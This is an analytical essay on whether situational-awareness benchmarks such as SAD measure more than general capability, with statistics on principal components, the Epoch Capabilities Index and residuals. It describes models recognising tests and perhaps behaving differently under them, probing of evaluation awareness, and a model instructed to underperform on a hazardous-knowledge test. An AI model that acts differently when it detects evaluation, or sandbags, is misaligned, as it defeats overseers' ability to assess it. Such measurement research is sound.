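# Do Situational Awareness Scores Measure Anything Beyond General Capability?

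## What situational-awareness tests measure and what the question asks

In AI research, situational awareness is a language model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, which does not require it to know anything about itself. Yet the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can usually state that they are AI models, name the company that built them and roughly describe their training. Safety testing is a major reason researchers measure situational awareness. In *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, Laine, Meinke and Evans (2023) noted that such knowledge can make a model more helpful, but that a model which recognises a test could also behave differently during it.

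Scores on situational-awareness tests have risen as models have improved, but so have scores on nearly all other benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). General capability is whatever makes a model do well or badly on many unrelated benchmarks at once. If it also accounts for situational-awareness scores, a developer who knows how well a model does at mathematics and coding already knows roughly how well it will answer questions about itself, and tracking those scores separately is wasted effort. Otherwise, the part of the scores that general capability doesn't explain may carry information about training that other tests don't provide.

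### The parts of situational awareness

A model can know many facts about models of its kind without applying any of them to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release such models, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and understands that all this applies to itself. Philosophers call this self-locating knowledge. The standard illustration is a film star with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that a certain film star must take medicine every day. He knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be that film star.

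Existing tests cover five parts of situational awareness, some of which resemble ordinary knowledge much more than others. Facts about the model itself resemble it most, such as whether the model has a body, how it handles text, and what it can influence in the world. The training text includes papers, textbooks and code that describe language models, so a model can learn much of this the way it learns chemistry.

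Predicting its own behaviour is harder for a model to learn from text. Here is an invented item in the style of SAD, the main dataset in the field: "Earlier you had to continue the words 'The ferry left the harbour at' with a single word. Which word did you give?" The right answer is whatever the model actually produces when given that request, and no document contains it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Binder and colleagues that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, even when the other models have trained on records of that behaviour. This result is hard to explain by general ability alone, because a capable outside model with the right data should then predict just as well.

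*Know Thyself?* (2025) emphasises that recognising one's own text is separate from claiming an identity, so a model that states its name has not shown that it can pick out a paragraph it wrote. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, a public table of models' answers to each question, includes items in which the model sees two passages by two writers, then two more passages, and must say which writer produced which.

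Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In a made-up item for this part, the model sees the line "my sourdough smells of nail varnish remover, is it ruined??" and must decide whether it more likely came from a test or from a user. The only clues are details such as the punctuation and the everyday subject.

The remaining part is acting on self-knowledge. An invented test item might read, "If you could carry a piano up a flight of stairs, reply in capital letters. If you could not, reply in lower case. Name a river." The model has to work out what it is without being asked, then format its reply accordingly. *Self-Awareness*, a proposed taxonomy and suite of tests, also distinguishes using a fact about oneself to answer questions from doing what the fact implies.

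An experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows why the separation matters. They fine-tuned models (gave them a short extra round of training) on descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. Then they prompted the models to reply as Pangolin to a question about the weather, without mentioning German. The models failed when the training data merely repeated each description, and began to succeed when it contained many paraphrases. Training on a fact was therefore not enough to make a model act on it. Accuracy also rose with model size, an early hint that the ability to act on such facts may increase with general capability.

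### How SAD is built

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that it has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the documentation for a public reimplementation, lists over 12,000 questions across 16 tasks. The "facts" and "influence" categories cover what a model is and what it can affect. "Introspection" covers a model's predictions about itself, and "self-recognition" covers recognizing its own text. In "stages", the model judges whether a piece of text probably comes from training, testing or real use. "Id-leverage" contains instructions that a model can follow only by working out what it is. "Anti-imitation", as its name suggests, rewards output that plain imitation of human writing would not produce.

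*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) criticises SAD for having no tasks in which a model must simulate its own execution. That seems a little harsh, since SAD's introspection items require the model to give the word it would have produced, but those items cover only short completions.

Most of the questions are multiple choice. An answer in the wrong format gets the average score of a random guess, which is a quarter of full credit on a question with four options. A model that cannot follow the format therefore scores at chance level rather than zero, and chance level varies by task.

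Running all of SAD is laborious because some tasks need text that the model under test has generated itself, and others need facts specific to that model. SAD-mini is a subset that is easier to run. It has 2,904 questions from five tasks, with 1,449 on facts, 255 on influence and 1,200 on stages. The facts questions, half of the total, test the part of situational awareness that most resembles general knowledge. SAD-mini omits the parts that resemble it least, which are self-prediction, recognition of one's own text and acting on self-knowledge. Scores on SAD-mini and full SAD are not comparable, although Inspect Evals reports that models rank in much the same order on both.

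A single total can hide large differences between tasks. When the Inspect Evals developers re-tested Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, it correctly answered 95 percent of the questions about how language models differ from people. It scored 52 percent on telling testing from real use, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and guessing would score 50 percent.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as "situational awareness". *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses several of SAD's tasks but classifies those on self-recognition and on what a model can plausibly do as "self-awareness". Its "situational awareness" category combines SAD's stage questions with causal reasoning, spotting misuse and a planning task about stacking blocks. A correlation between general capability and that category's score would tell us little about SAD, because much of the score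 reflects reasoning about things other than the model.

### The situating prompt, and two kinds of model

Many SAD questions exist in two forms, with and without a situating prompt. The prompt consists of the words "Remember that you are an LLM (Large Language Model)" and a sentence on what an LLM is. The stage questions also have a long version, which explains that models are tested before release and lists some clues to which stage the model is in. For example, text that seems to date from well after the model's training data suggests real use.

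Laine and colleagues reported the effect of such a reminder in their 2023 workshop paper, on an early version of the dataset that had only the influence and stages categories. Telling the model that it is a language model raised influence scores by 9 to 21 percentage points and had mixed effects on stages. Plausibly, the models already knew the relevant facts about language models, and the reminder led them to apply those facts to themselves. Knowing that it is a language model helps a model much less on stages, where it must judge whether a given snippet came from a benchmark or a customer. But the reminder may have raised influence scores merely by making clear whom the word "you" refers to.

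Whichever is right, scores obtained with and without the reminder measure somewhat different things. The Inspect Evals developers tested Claude 3 Haiku without the reminder and Opus, a larger model in the same family, with it. Their results are suitable for checking each model against its own published score, but not for comparing the two models.

The word "you" is difficult for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Asked whether it can bake a pizza, a base model may say yes, because people wrote most of the text it learned from and a person would often say yes. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. According to Berglund and colleagues, training on documents can teach a model how developers build language models, but it rewards predicting the next word, not accurate self-description. The later training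 does reward accurate self-description, though they thought it unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires at that stage. Researchers have run SAD on both base and chat models, which makes it possible to study what chat training adds.

### What "reduces to general capability" can mean

At least three claims go under this description, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the scores correlate, so models that do better on general benchmarks tend to do better on SAD. A stronger claim is that anyone who knows a new model's general capability can predict its SAD score so closely that running SAD adds no information. The claim about a shared ability is a causal one, that whatever produces the general scores also produces the SAD scores and models have no separate competence about themselves.

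Correlation does not bring close prediction with it. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a public tracker, lists SAD-mini scores for 23 models with their release dates, and date can serve here as a crude stand-in for capability. The scores climb over time, from 41 percent for OpenAI's davinci-002 of November 2022 to 85 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. Yet DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of January 2025, scored 56 percent. That is level with Claude Instant 1.2, which was 17 months older, and 19 points below OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out four months *before* R1. Anyone who had forecast R1's score from the trend would have missed by a wide margin. (TakeOverBench gives no prompt variant beside the scores, so some of the gap could come from differences in set-up.)

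Correlation also doesn't establish a shared ability. Mathematics scores might rise because developers use more computing power each year, while scores on questions about chatbots rise because the web fills up with articles about them. The two sets of scores would then rise together even without a common ability, and each would predict the other fairly well as long as the trends kept pace. One could test this by training the same model twice, once without the documents about language models. If removing those documents lowered the SAD scores but not the mathematics scores, the correlation would be due more to the two trends coinciding than to any single ability.

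Conversely, both scores could reflect a shared ability and one could still predict the other poorly, because a short test is noisy.

Recent papers tend not to separate these claims. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is "a distinct capability", mainly because among 18 models, some that are closely matched on general benchmarks differ substantially in their awareness scores. The benchmarks were Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These gaps are evidence against the prediction claim, at least for their composite score. They are much weaker evidence against a shared ability, since noise also produces gaps between matched models, and Li and colleagues also find that larger and more advanced models generally do better.

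*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt. They rated how well 19 studies, using models released up to mid-2025, support the presence of eight worrying properties in AI systems, and judged situational awareness "weakly implausible". One reason is that the positive studies do not separate self-knowledge from memorisation. They report that stricter scoring changes the verdict to "highly implausible", and that generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Memorisation bears directly on the question of a shared ability, because a model that answers questions about itself by recalling documents is doing what general-knowledge tests reward. That is a serious possibility for the facts in SAD-mini. Recall is a much poorer explanation when a model correctly predicts its own arbitrary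 one-word completion, so the answer may well differ from one part of situational awareness to another.

### Being able to tell, and saying so

All of this concerns a model's ability to tell what it is, or that it is under test. Developers who read through a model's transcripts usually see instead whether the model says so. Verbalised evaluation awareness is how often a model states, in its reasoning or its answer, that it may be under test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known instance in which Claude 3 Opus, searching a long text for information, remarked unprompted that an out-of-place sentence was probably a test. How often a model makes such remarks depends on its disposition to make them as well as its ability to recognise tests. A model might recognise tests reliably and almost never mention it, while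 another might voice the suspicion constantly, in real use as much as in tests. Training could also change how often a model makes these remarks without changing its ability to recognise tests.

Asking a model directly avoids the habit, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a question such as "does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. They instead used probes, simple classifiers that detect a distinction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from six sets of contrasting examples and scored them on SAD's questions about testing and real use. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best probe from each set scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The probe they went on to use scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that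 used only prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction. These probe scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose each probe's layer, out of 80, by its score on the same SAD task.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Shifting its activations along the probes' directions recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. They guess that the model did not rely on that representation when it underperformed. Probes and direct questions can therefore produce different results for the same model, and a fair comparison has to use the same items for both, as *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does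 with SAD's questions on testing and real use.

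## How a test score is compared with general capability

No test measures general capability directly, so researchers estimate it from models' scores on other benchmarks. They then check across many models how closely scores on a test such as SAD track that estimate, and examine the part of the test score that the estimate doesn't predict. Their choices at each step can change the answer.

### One number from many benchmarks

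The usual method, principal component analysis, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers first standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Otherwise a benchmark on which models score from 10 to 90 percent would count for more than one on which they all score between 60 and 70 percent.

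The analysis then gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's standardised scores vary as much as possible between models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always produce more variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score. Suppose three benchmarks have equal weights of 0.577, and a model is 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above average on them. Its capability score is 0.577 × (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5), or 1.73.

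In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks in areas such as commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. The average model scores zero. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

A first component always exists, even for benchmarks that have nothing to do with each other, so what matters is how much of the total variation it captures. Ren and colleagues' component captured 70.8 percent for the chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3 percent for 27 base models. This sounds like evidence for a single underlying ability, but it is mostly another way of stating how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

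(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The capability benchmarks in that study had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. For 12 benchmarks, the formula gives a share of 70 percent, which almost exactly matches the study's result. Shares are also not comparable between tables with different numbers of benchmarks. Even if the benchmarks are entirely unrelated, the first component's minimum share of the variation is 20 percent for five benchmarks and 8 percent for twelve.

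Other datasets show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor, a close relative of the first principal component, accounted for 66 percent of the variation between language models, compared with the 40 to 50 percent typical of human intelligence tests. They thought their figure was plausibly somewhat inflated because their benchmarks resemble each other more than the tests in a human battery do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also found one general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. They then built a new benchmark from three neuropsychological tests and concluded that it correlates with the standard benchmarks but also measures distinct abilities. The claim that SAD measures more than general capability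 has the same form.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index handles gaps

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but real tables of scores are mostly empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or under a fifth. Few models take both old and new benchmarks, because the old ones become too easy for new models and the new ones are too hard for old models.

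Their solution underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

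A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

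Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale because some models have been tested on several of them. Suppose one model has been tested on an old benchmark and a current one, and another model on the current one and a new one. Their scores on the current benchmark show how far apart the two models are, and that places the old and new benchmarks on the same scale even though no model has been tested on both. The index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, without assumptions about release dates or computing power. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

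The formula alone doesn't determine the units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling the scale and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and it publishes a 90 percent interval for every model except those two.

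Ho and colleagues measured how well a single number per model predicts scores on individual benchmarks. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The curve used for the predictions runs from 0 to 100 percent, but for a multiple-choice test like SAD it should start at the chance level.

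### Whether one axis is enough

Greg Burnham's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. Burnham included only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. The first component captured about half the variation. The weights he lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

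He then compared the sizes of the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise. A model scores high on the second component if, relative to its general capability, it is good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

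Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The median correlation between pairs of the 17 benchmarks was 0.73. Benchmarks on different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks on the same subject, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79, although the labels for these two figures are swapped between the summary and the methods note.

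Burnham offers two explanations for a dominant first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things, and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

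If the link between SAD scores and general capability is deep, the scores should rise with capability whatever developers do. If the link is contingent, a developer could break it by changing what training teaches models about themselves. Burnham suggests testing whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlates with general capability. SAD is arguably unusual, but it is far from an ideal candidate because chat training teaches models to describe themselves.

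The most obvious objection to using a single axis is that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues concede this and say they chose one number for simplicity. Their prediction errors differ systematically between model families. Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

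Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that benchmark scores have considerable structure beyond the first component. He removed that component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both test hard reasoning, still correlated at +0.59, whereas GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, correlated at −0.80. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor hides.

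Much of the negative correlation follows arithmetically from removing the first component. Once it is gone, a model that scores above expectation on some benchmarks has to score below it on others. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, this alone should produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations between particular benchmarks may still be real, but we can learn very little from the fact that most of them are negative.

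Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size rather than ability, because larger models do better on nearly everything and the standard methods don't separate the two. If he is right, a high correlation between SAD and "general capability" may show only that larger models score higher on SAD. Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with both capability and the computing power used in training, and the two figures were often close, which fits his argument.

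Another objection is that capability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the size of a gap in ECI depends on which S-shaped curve is assumed. Under the curve ECI uses, going from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark is one step of capability, and going from 27 to 88 percent is three. A different curve might fit the scores just as well and give different step sizes. Epoch AI agrees that absolute values are meaningless, but holds that equal differences on the scale should be equally impressive.

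This objection is serious for claims about how fast AI is improving. It matters less here because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models, and the essay notes that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks. But the size of a model's residual depends on the curve, especially for the strongest and weakest models.

### Correlating a test with the capability number

Once each model has a capability score, the second step is to run the test on the same models and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The test should not be one of the benchmarks used to calculate the capability score, or it will partly correlate with itself. ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with benchmarks that feed into it, which Epoch AI says is expected.

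*Safetywashing* was an influential early use of this method, on models from 2024 and before. Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety really measure capability, in which case a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of their results for chat models:

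| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.332 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.499 |
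| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

They called correlations under 40 percent low. For comparison, they used the average correlation of 67.5 percent between capability benchmarks and the 81.5 percent correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, which is 46 percent for a correlation of 0.675 and 16 percent for 0.40.

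A single cut-off for "low" correlation suits their purpose better than it suits the question about SAD. They were looking for benchmarks that improve automatically as models become more capable, whereas sycophancy scores get worse. But a correlation of −0.668 makes a score just as predictable from capability as one of +0.668, so only the size of the correlation matters when asking whether a test adds information beyond capability.

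Their results also suggest that scores on knowledge tests correlate much more strongly with capability than scores on tests of behavioural tendencies, although they warn against assuming this without measuring it. SAD includes both kinds of test. Its facts questions resemble those in ETHICS, which test knowledge, while its id-leverage instructions also test whether a model uses what it knows.

How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One standard measure correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent and another at 20.1 percent, for the same kind of model answering the same questions.

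*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a similar split. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records correlated at +0.71 with the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, while accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only +0.16. A correlation between "situational awareness" and capability therefore means little without the scoring rule.

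### What capability leaves unexplained

The third step is to look at what remains. Fit a line that predicts the test score from capability, and for each model compute

residual = actual score − (a + b × capability)

where a and b are the line's intercept and slope. A model that scores 55 percent when the line predicts 62 has a residual of −7 points. One can also express the difference on the capability scale, as Epoch AI does for particular subjects. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model at 160.

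Residuals can be large even when the correlation is high. Their standard deviation is √(1 − r²) times that of the test scores, so it is 60 percent as large when r = 0.80. If SAD scores had a standard deviation of 10 points between models, predictions from capability would typically be off by about 6 points. With r = 0.90, they would still typically be off by more than 4.

Residuals are only interesting if they relate to something else, for example how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Partial correlation measures this. It is the correlation between the test and the outcome after removing from each the part that capability predicts. With s for the situational-awareness score, y for the outcome and c for capability, the formula is

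partial r = (r_sy − r_cy × r_sc) / √((1 − r_cy²) × (1 − r_sc²))

Suppose the test correlates at 0.70 with the outcome and at 0.80 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.75 with the outcome. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, the denominator is 0.397, and the partial correlation is 0.25. The test adds fairly little to what capability already predicts, even though it correlates strongly with the outcome on its own.

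Incremental validity is the same idea in terms of prediction. It is the gain in R² when the test joins capability as a second predictor:

gain in R² = (r_sy − r_cy × r_sc)² / (1 − r_sc²)

In the example, capability alone accounts for 56.3 percent of the variation in the outcome, and capability and the test score together account for 59.0 percent, a gain of 2.8 points. This gain is the most useful of the three quantities for a forecaster because it shows how much the score improves predictions.

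It can also easily mislead, because adding any predictor, even a column of random numbers, raises R² in the data used to fit the line. With 16 models and capability already included as a predictor, random numbers would add 3.1 points on average, more than the test added in the example. Fitting the line on some models and measuring its errors on others avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues used partial rank correlation. They ranked the models on the safety score, the outcome and capability, predicted the safety and outcome ranks from the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals. Their capability score, the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, correlated at +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, which tests agents on multi-step tasks. After they adjusted for capability, no safety score correlated with τ²-bench success at more than 0.23 in either direction.

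Wang and colleagues leave open whether the safety scores add anything. With about 20 models, a partial correlation would have had to be around 0.62 for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They also stress that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, so "adjusted for capability" means adjusted for those two tests. The adjusted scores may still reflect general skills such as planning and using tools. The same would be true of SAD scores adjusted for a capability score based only on exam questions.

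### Four ways the numbers mislead

A correlation calculated from only a few models is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), known as Fisher's transformation, add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both results back to correlations. For r = 0.80 with 16 models, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.93. Capability would account for a quarter of the variation in test scores at the lower end and about 86 percent at the upper end, which would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the test is redundant. With 100 models and the same correlation, the interval would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.86.

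Even the Safetywashing cut-off of 0.40 looks uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of that size has a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, which includes the 0.675 that Ren and colleagues treat as typical of capability benchmarks.

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues shows how a correlation across a few models can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between correctly passing safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is roughly what one would expect from two unrelated scores. Fisher's confidence interval for the original result runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so it already included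 zero.

A high R² can also be misleading when it is based on few models. Ho and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores predicted METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, with an R² of 0.97, but they point out that this comparison included only about ten models. Their own index had an R² of 0.85, with roughly twice as many models.

Noise pushes correlations the other way, towards zero. A test with a limited number of questions never measures a model exactly, and two noisy measurements of the same thing will not agree perfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement noise, and the classical correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If r = 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the corrected correlation is

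0.80 / √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.91

The unexplained share of the variation falls from 36 percent to about 16 percent, so more than half of what looked like separate information was noise.

A test's reliability depends on the models tested as well as the questions. If models' scores for distinguishing testing from real use had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of 2.5 points for Claude 3 Opus would imply a reliability of about 0.94. For a more similar group of models, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability would be only 0.75. The correction for unreliability also does not reduce the uncertainty from testing few models. It changes the interval of 0.50 to 0.93 to one of 0.58 to 1.06, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

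Adjusting for a noisy capability score removes only part of capability's contribution to a correlation. If a situational-awareness test and some outcome each correlate at 0.80 with true capability and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.64. With a capability score whose reliability is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.26 instead of zero. That is as large as the partial correlation in the earlier example, and it comes entirely from capability that the adjustment missed. Kearns similarly criticises the use of principal component analysis because it treats benchmark scores as if they had no measurement error.

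Including models from a wide span of years inflates correlations. Early models do badly on everything and recent ones do well on most things, so almost any two tests will rank a pair of models released five years apart in the same order. Epoch AI notes that the data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, whereas Fiction.liveBench covers only models since December 2024, which leaves much more room for its results to differ from those of other benchmarks. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.80 across many years of models. Among models from the same period, with half the spread in capability, the correlation would be only 0.55, even if the fitted line and the scatter around it stayed the same.

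Krakauer estimated the effect by removing a linear time trend from each benchmark. Release date alone explained 47 to 72 percent of the variation in individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, compared with 0.82 before. (The 0.82 appears to come from a wider set of eight benchmarks; a 90 percent share across five implies about 0.87.) The general factor therefore reflects more than the passage of time.

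Removing the trend can also remove real differences in capability, since later models are more capable. The raw correlation is the relevant one for predicting the score of a model from any period, but the detrended correlation is more informative for choosing between models released within a few months of each other.

Finally, models are not independent of each other. A developer's models share training data, methods and often a common base model, so four Claude models provide less evidence than four models from separate companies. Suppose 16 models come from four families of four, and family accounts for 70 percent of the variation in both scores. A rule of thumb for clustered data then puts the effective number of models at

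16 / (1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5

With so few, the interval around r = 0.80 widens to between about 0.05 and 0.97.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one organisation's models at a time. Their correlation, which was +0.02 with every organisation included, then ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also resampled whole organisations instead of single models. Their strongest result was a partial correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Fisher's formula, which treats the 19 models as independent, would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling by organisation gave a wider interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

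## What happens when situational-awareness scores are set against capability scores

When Laine and colleagues published SAD in 2024, they reported that scores on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU only partly predicted SAD scores across 16 models. Uuk and colleagues describe the correlation with MMLU as moderate.

If MMLU predicts SAD only partly, SAD may measure something that MMLU misses. Uuk and colleagues instead emphasise the part that MMLU does predict, and question whether SAD measures situational awareness specifically. They also count the SAD paper as evidence against situational awareness in current models. That seems unjustified, because a correlation with MMLU may be a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't show that models lack knowledge of themselves. A model that knows a lot about most things could easily know a lot about itself too.

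### Why MMLU is a weak yardstick

Capability benchmarks also usually have a roughly moderate correlation with each other. The average correlation was 0.675 among the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied, and Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. So SAD's correlation with MMLU looks much like that of an ordinary capability benchmark, and doesn't by itself suggest that SAD measures a separate ability.

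A score on any single benchmark reflects general capability, skills specific to that benchmark, and noise. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.85 with MMLU and at 0.80 with a new test, and the two tests have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. MMLU would leave 54 percent of the variation in the new test unexplained, while a perfect measure of capability would leave 36 percent. A third of what looked like separate information would therefore come from MMLU being an imperfect measure of capability. With 16 models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.68 would run from 0.28 to 0.88, so the size of the unexplained part would also be very uncertain.

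MMLU also can't separate models well once they all score high on it. Epoch AI notes that on any benchmark, models of very different capability get similar results when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent. ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks, so it can still separate models when a single benchmark no longer can.

Other narrow measures have similar problems. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports scores for an LFM model, from a family developed by Liquid AI. Before the study's fine-tuning, the model scored 88.8 on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and 90.8 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, but only 42.4 on the SAD tasks that the study counted as valid. The model may be capable but lack self-knowledge, or Liquid AI may have trained it so heavily on mathematics and instruction following that a broader index could rank it much lower.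 Showing that SAD measures something beyond general capability therefore requires comparing SAD scores with a broad measure of capability.

### Seven models on both scales

The table below gives a rough comparison of SAD-mini scores from TakeOverBench with ECI values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The predicted scores come from a straight line fitted to seven models, a convenience sample of well-known models that appear in both sources. The last two rows show how well the line predicts the scores of two models left out of the fit.

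| Model | ECI | SAD-mini (%) | Predicted (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | 61 | 60.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 67 | 63.9 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.3 | 59 | 65.3 | −6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 66 | 66.6 | −0.6 |
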